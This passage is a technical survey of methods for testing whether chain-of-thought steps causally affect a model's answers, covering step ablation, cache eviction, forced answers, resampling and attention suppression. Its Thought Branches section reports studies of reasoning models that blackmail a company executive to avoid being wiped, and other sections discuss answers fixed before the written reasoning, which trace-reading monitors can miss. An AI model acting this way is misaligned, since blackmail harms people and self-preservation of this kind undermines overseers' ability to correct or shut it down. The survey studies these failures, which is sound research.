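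In the vast majority of cases, none of the four had a meaningful effect, and their outcomes were highly correlated. Nikankin and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, meaning that the model can recover the answer from other steps. They give no figures for this experiment.

The correlation is odd because the four interventions remove different things. Deleting a step or replacing it with filler removes its content, while paraphrasing keeps it. Averaging the activations mostly removes what the step had taken from its context, since the activations still come from the same words. If a step mattered for its content, deleting it should do harm but paraphrasing it should not. Perhaps the few effects came mainly from fragile traces, where almost any change could alter the answer.

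The design makes two of the three explanations less likely. Nikankin and colleagues kept only problems that the model got wrong in at least four of five attempts without reasoning, so it rarely had the answer in advance. They also asked for the answer immediately after the trace, so the model couldn't derive anything again in writing. That leaves the possibility that the steps had copies elsewhere in the trace or never mattered. Many of them probably didn't matter, so the paper would have to report results for the important steps separately to show that redundancy protects them.

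Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, define a similar test called leave-one-out ablation. They delete each step in turn and call it critical if the answer becomes wrong. This test can miss a needed step when another step repeats its information. Suppose the pen trace reads "3 × 2 = 6. So Tom bought 6 pens." and the model needs at least one of these sentences to answer. Deleting either one leaves the other, so neither counts as critical. The test can also miss earlier steps if the trace goes on to "6 + 5 = 11", because the model can copy the 11 whatever the researcher deletes before it.

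A copy hides an effect only if the intervention leaves the copy unchanged. Suppose a researcher patches the first 6 to encode an 8 and lets the model write the rest. The model may then write "So Tom bought 8 pens", and later steps that use this sentence also get the 8. Copies are therefore most likely to cause a false null when they come before the patched step, or when the researcher keeps the original later text. In Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's lookup problems, most intermediate names appear only once in the trace and the model writes everything after the patch, which may partly explain the large effects they found.

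### Finding a group of steps that is enough

Because single-step tests showed so little, Nikankin and colleagues looked for the smallest group of steps from which the model could still answer. They call a group $T$ sufficient if the model usually gives the correct answer $a^*$ when it sees only the problem $x$, the steps in $T$ and a prompt $\sigma$ such as "So the answer is":

$$\mathrm{Sufficiency}(T) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} \mathbf{1}\big[M_k(x, T, \sigma) = a^*\big]$$

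Here $M_k$ is the $k$-th of five sampled answers, and at least four must be right. By this measure alone, the single sentence "The answer is 11" would be sufficient. To exclude such groups, they also require that the model could plausibly have written the steps in $T$ straight after the problem. With PPL for perplexity and $o$ for the full trace,

$$\mathrm{Attainability}(T) = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{PPL}(T) - \mathrm{PPL}(o)}{\mathrm{PPL}(\sigma a^*) - \mathrm{PPL}(o)}$$

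This score is 1 if the group is as predictable as the full trace, and 0 if the group is as surprising as the correct answer would be with no reasoning before it. The score must be at least 0.8.

Nobody can test every group of steps, since a 60-step trace has about $10^{18}$ groups. Nikankin and colleagues first remove steps that reveal the answer and cut the trace at the earliest point where the model can answer. They then remove the remaining steps one at a time, putting a step back if either score falls below 0.8 without it.

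They tried removing steps in three orders. Ordering the steps by their influence on later text, estimated from gradients, left 18% to 31% of the shortened trace, depending on the model and dataset. An order chosen by Gemini 2.5 Pro left 31% to 43%, and a random order left 22% to 33%. They conclude that a model's internals are a better guide than the text to which steps matter. The gradient order left less of the trace than the random order in nine of ten comparisons, but the difference was usually only a few percentage points.

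The random order's success could mean that every order keeps the same indispensable steps, or that many different groups of steps are sufficient. The single-step results favour the second explanation. If every sufficient group contained a particular step, deleting that step alone would have changed the answer. Single deletions almost never did, so few steps can be indispensable, provided both tests cover the same part of the trace. In the pen trace, one order would keep "3 × 2 = 6" and another would keep "So Tom bought 6 pens", so it would be arbitrary to call the surviving sentence important and the other removable.

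### When most of the cache is gone

Engineers have run a much more drastic version of this experiment to save memory. The KV cache grows with every token, so some systems delete, or evict, part of it while the model is still reasoning. Most methods score the entries and keep those that seem most useful. *Random Attention* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the prompt's entries and a random selection of the others, chosen separately in each attention head. Across four models and six reasoning tasks, this did about as well as the best of the scoring methods tested.

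The table gives Qwen3-4B's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, when the cache holds about a quarter of a typical trace.

| What the cache keeps | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everything | 93.9% |
| The prompt and random reasoning tokens | 87.4% |
| The prompt and the most recent tokens | 84.3% |
| Random tokens from the prompt and the reasoning | 45.9% |
| The most recent tokens only | 24.6% |

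Losing most of the reasoning lowered the score by 6.5 points, and losing parts of the question as well lowered it far more. Wang and colleagues attribute this difference to redundancy, since the model keeps restating the results it still needs but rarely restates the question.

They also found a second kind of copy. Each head that stores keys and values has its own entry for every token, so a fact can disappear from one head and survive in another. They inserted a made-up fact such as "Let zq = 4729" into real traces, 1,536 tokens before a question that required it, and controlled which of Qwen3-4B's eight key-value heads kept it. The model gave the right value in 3% of trials when only the best single head kept the fact, 60% when the best two did, and 99% when all eight did. A researcher who blocks attention to a step in only some heads could easily miss a real effect. Bogdan and colleagues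 avoid this by blocking every head.

On real maths traces, copies across heads hardly affected accuracy, which stayed within 0.3 points of the original method's when every head kept the same random positions. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that repetition in the text was enough to preserve accuracy.

A fact that appears only once is not protected by duplication. In one experiment, a passcode appeared early in a trace and the model was asked for it 57 rounds of eviction later. With random eviction, the model never produced it. With R-KV, a scoring method that favours entries unlike the others, it did so in 84% of traces. The failure of random eviction is unsurprising, because an old entry has to survive every round. If each round kept 90% of the entries, the chance of surviving 57 rounds in a given head would be about 1 in 400. Because duplicates can also compensate for a changed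 step, a single-step test is most likely to find an effect when the step contains something that appears nowhere else.

Eviction is only indirect evidence that the text contains copies. Before a token is evicted, information from it may already be stored at later positions. The model also keeps writing after each eviction and still has the whole question, so it can recompute a lost result. Recomputation would explain the importance of the prompt just as well as copies would.

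### Working the result out again

A model that has to redo lost work should produce a longer trace. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Fewer Tokens, Smaller Cache*, using R-KV at a compression rate of 25% on two models distilled from DeepSeek R1.

| Model and task | Accuracy, full cache | Accuracy, compressed | Change in tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-based 7B, GSM8K | 88.1% | 87.5% | +99% |
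| Qwen-based 7B, MATH-500 | 87.8% | 89.0% | +39% |
| Llama-based 8B, MATH-500 | 83.8% | 61.0% | +79% |

With cache entries missing, the Qwen-based model was about as accurate on GSM8K as before but wrote twice as much. Judged by its answers alone, the missing entries would have seemed hardly to matter. The Llama-based model also wrote much more, but it got many more answers wrong, so its extra text can't all be successful recovery. Some of it may be aimless repetition, but token counts alone don't show whether text is repetition or new calculation.

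Zhu and colleagues report that, at the same compression rate, output was longer on 79.8% of the MATH-500 problems. The baseline is about 50%, since two samples from an unchanged model also differ in length and either can be longer.

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested recovery more directly by editing text. They took correct traces, changed the reasoning at a point between 10% and 90% of the way through, and deleted everything after it. The same model then wrote the rest eight times, and they counted it as having recovered if at least five of the answers were right. Some changes added a wrong step or a false mathematical fact, while others replaced a step with a paragraph from Wikipedia or the opening of an unrelated line of reasoning.

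The nine models, of up to 32 billion parameters, almost always recovered in most conditions, although the smallest did noticeably worse. In one example, a model working on a two-digit number received a passage about slavery and the US constitution, wrote that the passage was unrelated to its problem, and returned to the number. Normally, about 15% of sentences in these traces expressed doubt. The share rose sharply after most of the changes and returned to normal within about five sentences.

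von Recum and colleagues conclude that doubt is central to recovery. They tested this on logic problems by adding the word "Wait" after each change. When the change was an early switch to an unrelated topic, this raised the recovery rate by 20.5 percentage points. After a wrong step, it helped by less than one point, though the models already recovered so often that there was little left to gain.

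Recovery also made the traces longer, but a benign edit had a similar effect in some models. For QwQ-32B, adding a wrong step lengthened the trace by 16%, while adding a correct step written by another model lengthened it by 8%. Only the difference can be due to the error. For Phi-4-reasoning-plus, the increases were 390% with the wrong step and 404% with the correct one, so the error apparently added nothing. Part of the increase may arise because the original traces were all correct and excluded the longest 2%, so new samples would tend to be longer even without an edit.

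These experiments don't separate re-derivation from other explanations. Most of the edits left the earlier steps unchanged, so the model could have used copies in those steps. All nine models, including one with only 1.5 billion parameters, had already solved every problem, so some of the larger ones may not have needed to reason at all.

When another model rewrote the whole trace up to the chosen point without changing its meaning, accuracy fell more consistently than after any other edit. The share of sentences expressing doubt dropped to about 8%, and seven of the nine models wrote shorter traces. The rewritten text probably led them to check their work less. A researcher who replaced a step with smoother text and saw accuracy fall might wrongly conclude that the model needed the original step's content.

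A patch can trigger the same kind of recovery. Suppose the patched 6 leads the model to write "8 + 5 = 13. Wait, 3 packs of 2 is 6, so 11." The patch had the predicted effect on the next step, but flip-to-target would not count it.

### Answers available before the reasoning

The truncation test in Zhai and colleagues measures how early a model could have stopped. They take a correct trace of $N$ steps, cut it after step $k$ and force the model to answer. If $k^*$ is the earliest cut that gives the right answer, the redundancy of the trace is

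$$\rho = 1 - \frac{k^*}{N}$$

Across four models and two maths benchmarks, the average redundancy ranged from 61% to 93%. In six of the eight model-benchmark pairs, the median $k^*$ was 1, so at least half of the traces needed only their first step.

However, the lowest possible value of $k^*$ is 1. If a model can answer from the question alone, the formula still counts the first step as necessary and the rest as redundant. A median of 1 therefore can't distinguish a useful first step from no need to reason at all. The rule also requires only one correct answer at any cut, even if the model gets later cuts wrong, so a trace of 60 steps gives the model many chances to guess correctly.

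Zhai and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-4o-mini reading the shortened traces. For traces by Qwen3-30B-Thinking on MATH-500, redundancy fell from 91% to 31%. If the early steps had contained the answer, GPT-4o-mini could have copied it, so Qwen3 was probably working out much of the answer itself. Zhai and colleagues suggest instead that Qwen3 is better at reading its own style of reasoning. GPT-4o-mini may also be worse at these problems.

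Early answers become less common as problems get harder. At the highest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels, the models needed 16 to 32 steps on average.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested whether a model's answer can be predicted from its activations before it starts writing. They used five ordinary instruction-tuned models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, and questions with two possible answers, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible. From activations at the last token of the prompt, they built a difference-of-means vector $w$, which points from questions the model went on to answer with "no" towards those it answered with "yes". They then scored new questions by how closely their activations aligned with $w$. In 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task, the score predicted the model's eventual answer with an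 AUROC above 0.9. The score was least predictive on logical deduction, with AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.88. Writing out the reasoning also helped most on that task, for example raising Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65% to 90%. We would expect this if the models work out the answer in the trace only when they need to.

To test whether the direction affects the answer, Cox and colleagues added multiples of $w$ to the activations at every token after the prompt. This changed the answer more often than adding a random perpendicular vector of the same length. But the steering didn't change the activation where they had found the early answer, and it altered all the reasoning that followed. In one example, the steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and drew its conclusion from that, so the steering may have changed the answer by changing the written reasoning. In other cases, the model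 stated true premises and then gave an answer that didn't follow from them, which is better evidence that the steering affected the answer without acting through the written reasoning. Patching only the last token of the prompt, then letting the model write freely, would test whether the early answer influences the final one.

The result may not extend to models trained to reason at length. In the one reasoning model tested, adding either vector rarely changed the answer.

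A model that has an early answer can still follow its trace when the trace supports a different one. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with three dots, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations. They also replaced it with faulty reasoning that supported the opposite answer. On questions about whether a sentence contains an anachronism, every model then changed its answer more than half the time, although reasoning did little for accuracy on this task overall. These results make it more plausible that the two audits of Qwen3-4B had different results because they used different donors.

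### Telling the explanations apart

Suppose the trace stops at "3 × 2 = 6. So Tom bought 6 pens." The researcher either asks for the final answer immediately or lets the model continue. The table lists the results to expect if only one explanation applies.

| Test | Copies | Re-derivation | Early answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trace, answer at once | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| One statement of the 6 disabled, answer at once | Right | Wrong | Right |
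| Every statement disabled, answer at once | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Every statement disabled, model continues | Wrong | Right, after extra work | Right |

Real models will often combine these strategies. A model might read a copy if there is one and multiply again if there isn't. Such a model would fail only when it has neither a copy nor room to write out the multiplication. The test with no trace also checks whether the model can multiply silently while it answers, which the researcher needs to rule out.

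If two reasoning steps duplicate each other, disabling both should do more damage than the sum of their separate effects, as with backup components. Disabling two steps also disrupts the trace more than disabling one, so the researcher should also compare the joint effect with the sum of the separate effects for pairs of unrelated steps of similar length.

Finding all the copies is harder. A search for "6" will find sixes that mean something else and miss "half a dozen". Later activations may also carry the product even where the text doesn't mention it. A group test such as the one in Nikankin and colleagues avoids the search by removing steps without first identifying which ones are duplicates. But it only shows which steps are enough, and it leaves a trace with gaps that the model would not normally produce.

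To check for re-derivation, the researcher should record what the model writes after the patch and how long it continues, as well as the answer. The best comparison is a patch that shouldn't matter, such as one from another run in which the product is also 6. If the model corrects itself or repeats the multiplication more often after the patch with an 8 than after the harmless one, the step had an effect, even if the answer is always 11.

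### Does a redundant step count as used?

Nikankin and colleagues consider it a form of unfaithfulness when a step looks significant but the model can do without it. On this view, a step counts as used only if the answer depends on it. This standard is easy to test and sensible for someone who wants shorter and cheaper traces. But when a trace states the result 6 twice, it has the awkward consequence that neither statement counts as used, even though the model fails when both are removed.

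Alternatively, a step counts as used if the model drew on it in the ordinary run. If the model took the 6 from "So Tom bought 6 pens", it used that sentence, even if it could have found the 6 elsewhere. In the same way, a person who reads a phone number off one of two identical notes has used that note. This definition is closer to what most people mean by "used", but it is much harder to test. Attention gives every earlier token at least a tiny weight, so without a threshold almost every step would count.

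Zhai and colleagues measure whether the model still needs a step, which they distinguish from whether it wrote the step in vain. But they also argue that excess reasoning is an unavoidable result of training that rewards correct answers regardless of length. In their mathematical model, a problem requires $K$ successful moves, and each attempt succeeds with probability $p$. They claim that every optimal strategy has an infinite expected length. But a strategy that stops as soon as it has $K$ successes always solves the problem, and it needs only $K/p$ attempts on average. The claim could hold only for a model that can't tell when it has finished, and their proof uses a strategy that can. Their argument therefore doesn't show that such training requires long traces, though it may allow them.

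Evidence from inside the model is also inconclusive. Nikankin and colleagues trained classifiers that could tell important steps from removable ones with at least 80% accuracy, using only activations from before the model wrote the later steps. But classifiers worked equally well on the activations of another model that had only read the trace, so they may detect what a step contributes to the solution rather than how the original model used it.

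People who supervise a model by reading its trace need to know whether the answer depends on the written product at all. Disabling every statement of it together can test this. It rarely matters to them which of two identical statements the model used, since both contain the same information. An early answer is more worrying, because the trace may then show nothing about how the model reached it.

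Tests on a finished trace can also miss what a step did while the model was writing. The model may have written "So Tom bought 6 pens" only because it had just written "3 × 2 = 6". Deleting the calculation afterwards leaves the sentence about Tom, which still contains the 6, so the calculation looks redundant.

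## Effects that spread through a long trace

A patch on one step of a long trace changes the activations of later tokens that attend to that step, which slightly shifts the model's next-token probabilities. The text stays the same until sampling picks a token it would not have picked without the patch. From then on, each new token depends on different text as well as different activations, and the rest of the trace can diverge completely from the original.

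Even a tiny shift in token probabilities will usually make the patched and unpatched runs diverge if the trace is long enough. Suppose a patch moves 0.1% of the probability from some tokens to others at every later position. As Mahale explains in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026), the two runs can then produce the same token at most 99.9% of the time, however the researcher matches their random draws. The chance that they agree on 4,000 tokens in a row is at most $0.999^{4000}$, or about 2%.

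Two runs can also diverge without any patch. Mahale cites a test in which a model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing the most probable token, and still produced 80 different texts. The texts were identical for the first 102 tokens and then diverged, because the arithmetic depends slightly on how busy the server is. A researcher therefore needs to replay the unpatched run several times, or these differences will look like effects of the patch.

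### Direct and total effects

Let $s$ be the step's original activations and $s'$ the patched ones. $R(s)$ is the text the model writes after the step, and $Y$ is 1 if the final answer is the one predicted for the patch and 0 otherwise. The total effect compares runs in which the model writes its own continuation each time:

$$TE = \mathbb{E}\big[Y(s', R(s'))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[Y(s, R(s))\big]$$

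The direct effect keeps the text from the unpatched run:

$$DE = \mathbb{E}\big[Y(s', R(s))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[Y(s, R(s))\big]$$

The difference, $TE - DE$, is the mediated effect, which reaches the answer through changes in the later text.

In the pen problem, suppose a patch makes the "6" encode an 8. The model uses this value to write its next step and then copies the result of that step as its answer. Three ways of running the test give different results.

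| Test | Text after the step | What it measures | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free continuation | "8 + 5 = 13", written by the patched model | Total effect | 13 |
| Fixed-trace replay | "6 + 5 = 11", kept from the original run | Direct effect | 11 |
| Forced early answer | None | Effect on the answer the model would give if it stopped here | 13, if the model can add 5 silently |

The total effect is 1 and the direct effect is 0, even though the model uses the product exactly as the trace suggests. A null result from fixed-trace replay is therefore a false null if the researcher takes it to mean that the step did nothing. A large direct effect would be more worrying for someone who supervises the model by reading its trace, because the step would affect the answer in a way the later text does not show.

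The effect is direct only in that it bypasses the text. The patched "6" can still change the activations at the "11", and the final answer can depend on those activations.

Holding the text fixed also creates an unlikely run, since a model that has taken in the 8 would rarely write "6 + 5". Mahale measures how unlikely such text is, using simulated chains of decisions rather than a language model. In one chain, a later step copies an earlier one 90% of the time. The chain would have produced the fixed text in only 9.7% of cases when the intervention changed the earlier step, compared with 89.9% when it left the step unchanged. Averaging the two hides the problem, because the expected average is 50% however reliable the copying is. A researcher can check for this problem in a language model by computing the probability of the original text after the patch, using only runs in which the patch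 changed the step.

### When the total effect misleads

Direct and mediated effects can cancel out. Suppose the patched 8 makes the model more likely to answer 13, but also more likely to write a check that catches the error. If the two effects are equally strong, the total effect is zero. In Mahale's example, an AI agent retrieves a document that supports approving an application but also leads a later check to raise a flag. When the researcher reuses the original random draws in Mahale's simulated chain, the decisive step has a total effect of exactly zero in about one run in ten, even though its direct effect in those runs is 0.25.

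For the same reason, the share of an effect that passes through the text can be meaningless. In another of Mahale's chains, the total effect is 0.30 and the direct effect is −0.10, so the mediated effect is 0.40, or 133% of the total.

A more common mistake is to compare new continuations with the single trace the researcher started from. Mahale's chain begins with a coin flip that affects nothing. In the original run, the outcome is 1, but the average over all runs is 0.5. If a researcher redraws the coin flip and everything after it, the average outcome is 0.5, which looks like an effect of −0.5. Redrawing the decisive step also gives −0.5.

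Researchers can correct for this by comparing these runs with others that keep the step and resample only what follows. The useless coin flip then has no effect, and the decisive step has an effect of −0.45. Likewise, if a researcher patches a trace that ended correctly and the model then answers correctly 60% of the time, the patch did not necessarily lower accuracy by 40 points, because the model might have scored 60% from that point without it.

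### Replaying a finished trace

Researchers can use fixed-trace replay to separate the loss of stored information from changes in what the model writes. *Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?* (Ai, He and Guo, 2026) used it to study cache compression. The uncompressed model first wrote a complete trace for each problem. Each compression method then compressed the trace's cache entries and left the question's intact. The model resumed writing immediately after the trace, so the reasoning text was the same for every method.

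The researchers tested ten methods that delete tokens from the cache and one, KIVI, that keeps every token at lower precision. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B on three years of problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. SnapKV, which selects tokens by the attention they receive, kept only 256 tokens. For the last column, they inserted a wrong answer into the trace.

| Cache | Correct answers | Correct answers with faulty reasoning | Answers unchanged by the inserted error |
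|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 67.4% | 4.3% | 92.8% |
| KIVI | 67.4% | 4.5% | 90.7% |
| SnapKV | 50.0% | 65.5% | 61.6% |

With SnapKV, the model often gave the right answer but could no longer justify it. In 94% of these cases, it started from the answer and gave an unsupported argument for it. The answer usually appears near the end of a finished trace, so the model may need only a few retained tokens to copy it.

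Ai and colleagues also let the compressed models write their own traces, on the 2026 AIME problems and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On AIME, accuracy fell 30 points, from 56.7% with the full cache to 26.7% with SnapKV, compared with 17 points in the replay test, though the replay figure covers all three years. The share of answers that survived the inserted error fell from 91.1% to 30.0%. They conclude that the pattern persists, but none of SnapKV's correct AIME answers had faulty reasoning in this test, compared with 11.8% for the full cache. SnapKV had only 8 correct answers out of 30 and the full cache had 17, so these percentages are weak evidence either way. On AIME, the gap between answers and reasoning may depend largely on having a finished trace to copy from.

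The intervention affects most of the trace at once, so it can't show what any particular step does. Ai and colleagues make the same point about individual cache entries and limit their causal claims to the compression as a whole.

### Forced answers and resampling

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan and colleagues compared forced early answers with free continuations, using DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. They ran the model ten times on each of 1,000 competition problems and chose ten problems that it solved 25% to 75% of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem, and these 20 traces averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. They considered the model to have settled on an answer once over 98% of continuations gave the same one, and analysed only the sentences before that point.

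The forced-answer test stopped the model after every sentence, added a phrase to prompt a final answer, and sampled 100 answers. A sentence's importance was the KL divergence between the answer distributions just before and just after it.

For the resampling test, they generated 100 continuations from just before each sentence $S_i$, so that the model wrote a new sentence $T_i$ in its place, and 100 from just after it. They counted only replacements that differed in meaning, meaning that a measure of similarity between the two sentences was below its median of 0.8. If $A$ is the answer with the original sentence and $A'$ the answer with a replacement, the importance is

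$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{KL}\Big[p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\ \Big\|\ p(A)\Big]$$

Calculations were the most important kind of sentence with forced answers, but plans and expressions of uncertainty (including backtracking) were the most important with resampling. A smaller Llama-based model showed the same difference on the same problems.

For example, one of the problems is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model first considers 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, not 0110. In sentence 13, the model decides to convert the number to decimal first, and the accuracy of its continuations rises sharply. Forcing an answer at that point misses the change, because the model has chosen a better method but has not yet carried it out.

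The calculations that follow have the opposite pattern. They give the model new results, which change its forced answers. But if the researcher removes a calculation and lets the model continue, the model will usually write an equivalent one, since the plan still includes that step. Resampling therefore gives the calculation a low score, even though the answer depends on its result.

By contrast, a patch that turns a 6 into an 8 tests whether the answer would change if the calculation had a different result. So a low resampling score for a calculation is no reason to distrust a large patching effect at the same step.

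*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) counts a step as decorative if slightly altering its numbers has little effect on the answer the model gives when forced to answer early. By this standard, a plan like sentence 13 could look decorative even though it redirects the rest of the trace.

Forced answers can still help separate direct from total effects. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) measures how an attribute in the prompt affects an answer forced at the earliest point where the model's answer is settled. This direct effect was about 7% of the total effect for a patient's sex and 14% for "query on thyroxine". Most of the influence therefore seems to have passed through the written reasoning, though the test concerns information in the prompt, not a step in the trace.

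### Ideas that return and edits that fade

Resampling one sentence doesn't stop the model from expressing the same idea later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tried to correct for this. They gave four reasoning models a scenario in which an AI assistant learns that a company executive plans to wipe it and is having an affair, and they studied traces that ended in blackmail. With the ordinary resampling measure, all kinds of sentences looked about equally important. When they kept only the continuations in which the removed idea never reappeared, sentences that formed a plan stood out, while statements about self-preservation had almost no effect.

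The correction introduces bias because it selects continuations by what happens after the intervention. If the removed sentence is a plan to threaten the executive, continuations that never mention a similar plan will rarely end in blackmail, regardless of the original sentence's effect. Some of the measured importance of planning therefore comes from this selection.

Macar and colleagues also inserted sentences meant to discourage blackmail, for example by raising a doubt. Some were sentences the model could plausibly have written at that point, and others came from elsewhere, such as handwritten ones. In the text just after the insertion, the model changed its plan about equally often, 67.4% of the time with its own sentences and 64.7% with handwritten ones. Yet the handwritten sentences had almost no effect on the final decision, while the model's own sometimes eliminated blackmail entirely.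 An intervention can therefore clearly change the text right after it but have little effect on the final decision.

*Thought Editing*, by contrast, reports that inserting steering text at random generally worked better than the more elaborate methods it tested, across five settings including blackmail. The wording and number of insertions may matter more than whether the model would have written them itself. The model might never have produced a patched activation either, so the effect of a patch may fade in the same way, but neither study tested patches.

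### Blocking attention to a sentence

Bogdan and colleagues also looked directly at the model's attention and found that some heads, which they call receiver heads, concentrate on a few earlier sentences, especially plans, expressions of uncertainty and checks. A sentence's receiver-head score correlated with its effect on later sentences under resampling, but only at 0.22. Ablating the strongest 512 receiver heads, out of 1,920 heads in the model, lowered accuracy from 64.1% to 27.7%, while ablating 512 other heads from the same layers lowered it to 37.3%. When they ablated 256 heads, the difference between the two groups was too small to be clear.

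*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) applied the same score to a 7-billion-parameter model and also found that many high-scoring sentences plan or reflect. But it used attention as its measure of influence, so it does not independently confirm that these sentences affect the answer.

Attention suppression tests a sentence's causal effect by stopping later tokens from attending to it. Bogdan and colleagues keep the original text, so this is a form of fixed-trace replay. It should therefore detect direct links between sentences, whereas resampling measures total effects.

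Across all pairs of sentences, the two measures had an average rank correlation of 0.20, and the correlation was positive in 19 of the 20 traces. The average was 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart, where total effects have less time to spread. Squaring these correlations, one ranking accounts for about 4% of the variation in the other, or 12% for nearby sentences.

Some disagreement is to be expected because the measures have different targets, and noise in the resampling estimates lowers the correlation further. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the reliabilities of the two measures, then

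$$\rho_{\text{observed}} = \rho_{\text{true}}\sqrt{r_1 r_2}$$

If resampling had a reliability of 0.5 and suppression a reliability of 1, an observed correlation of 0.20 would correspond to a true correlation of only 0.28. Splitting the rollouts in half and correlating the results from each half would give a better estimate of the reliability.

Distance may also produce some of the agreement. If both measures tend to be higher for neighbouring sentences, they will correlate even if they disagree about which neighbours matter. Distance is less likely to be the whole explanation, though, because the correlation is higher among nearby pairs. The results suggest that suppression detects something real on average, but they only weakly support trusting any single link. Bogdan and colleagues nevertheless trace several individual links in the binary-digits problem, such as one from sentence 12 to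 sentence 43.

*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) also objects that KL divergence measures any change in the predictions at a sentence's position, not how the intervention affected the sentence the model wrote. Suppression could move probability between two unlikely words and leave the original word just as probable. The paper adds that suppressing one sentence at a time doesn't show the effect of suppressing several together, which matters if another sentence repeats the suppressed content.

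Suppression can also create off-distribution activations, because attention weights must add up to 1. If a head gives a share $m$ of its attention to the blocked sentence, and nothing else has changed yet, the weight $a_j$ on every other token $j$ becomes

$$a'_j = \frac{a_j}{1 - m}$$

When a sentence is blocked, a head that gave it 10% of its attention gives every other token 11% more than before. A head that gave it 90% gives the others ten times as much, and adds a mix of their values that it might never produce in an ordinary run. Blocking a sentence therefore disturbs the heads that focus on it most. Bogdan and colleagues observe that suppression and receiver heads often pick out the same sentences, but this disturbance could explain some of the overlap. A useful control would block an uninformative passage that receives equally concentrated attention.

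The mask's effect also depends on which tokens it applies to. *CASE* (2026) blocks the path from an instruction to the answer, but notes that information from the instruction remains in the activations of the reasoning tokens. Bogdan and colleagues avoid this by blocking attention from every later token at every layer, though results already copied into the later text remain.

### What 100 rollouts can detect

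Resampling doesn't require unnatural activations, but its estimates are noisy. If a model answers correctly about half the time, the 95% margin of error for the difference between two sets of 100 rollouts is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100}} \approx 0.139$$

or about 14 percentage points either way. A measured difference of 10 points is therefore compatible with anything from a 4-point fall to a 24-point rise.

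If a trace has 144 sentences and none of them affects accuracy, about seven will still appear to have a significant effect, and the largest measured difference will typically be around 20 points. A top-ranked sentence therefore needs to be retested with new rollouts before anyone tries to explain its effect.

Real but small effects are even harder to find. With 100 rollouts in each arm, a sentence that raises accuracy by 2 points would produce a significant result only about 6% of the time, hardly more often than a sentence with no effect. Reducing the margin of error to 2 points takes about 4,800 rollouts per arm, or roughly 700,000 for the whole trace.

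The semantic filter in *Thought Anchors* makes the problem worse, because it discards replacements that resemble the original. Bogdan and colleagues warn that estimates become unreliable when fewer than about ten replacements remain. KL divergence also can't be negative, so noise raises it instead of averaging out. With two possible answers and no real effect, the expected value is roughly

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_2}\right)$$

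where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of rollouts. This is 0.01 with 100 in each arm, but 0.055 with 10 in one arm and 100 in the other. For comparison, a real change in accuracy from 50% to 60% gives about 0.02. Calculations tend to have fewer usable replacements than plans, so this bias should make calculations look more important. It can't explain why plans ranked higher.

Matching the random draws in the two arms reduces noise while the texts stay the same, but in a long trace they soon diverge. Reusing a random seed is a poor way to match the draws. In Mahale's simulations, when 18% of the probability had moved to different tokens, the best matching method made the two runs pick the same token 82% of the time. Reusing the same random number did so between 0.4% and 63% of the time, depending on vocabulary size and how spread out the probabilities were.

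Always choosing the most probable token avoids sampling noise but tests only one continuation. Whether a small patch redirects that continuation may not reflect the patch's average effect across sampled continuations.

### Many small effects

Suppose 30 sentences in a row each raise accuracy by 2 points, from 20% at the start to 80% at the end. Testing the sentences individually would probably detect no effect. But comparing 100 rollouts from before the first sentence with 100 from after the last would show a 60-point rise, with a margin of error of about 11 points. Researchers should therefore test stretches of a trace as well as single sentences before concluding that none of the sentences matter.

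Macar and colleagues used this approach to study hints. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a remark that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. For each of 40 questions on which the hint was effective, they took a trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They added the first sentence of the trace to a prompt without the hint, then the first two, and so on, generating 100 continuations each time.

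The model gave the hinted answer more often as more of the trace was moved. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible for most of it. The hint also made the model write "Wait" 30% less often, which suggests that the hint affected many small decisions about whether to reconsider.

The gradual rise doesn't prove that the hint caused each small push, because every trace in the test ended in the hinted answer. Any trace that ends in a given answer will tend to make that answer more likely as the model processes more of the trace. The right comparison would be with traces that reached the same wrong answer without a hint.

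Pooling similar sentences from many traces is another way to detect small effects. Macar and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B whether to interview a job applicant, using eight prompts and varying the name in each to suggest different genders and ethnicities. They generated 500 traces for each version and continued each trace only once from every sentence. Then they grouped sentences with similar meanings and averaged the change in the model's decision across each group. A group of 2,000 sentences, for example, would have a margin of error of about 3 points instead of 14. Sentences that described the applicant as overqualified made an interview less likely. But the average can hide a sentence that makes an interview more likely in one trace and less likely in another.

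Comparing probabilities on a fixed text can also avoid sampling noise. Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, gave two models descriptions of personal conflicts and asked whether the writer was in the wrong. In one version of the prompt, the user suggested that the writer was. They ran the same response under both prompts and measured the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities at every position.

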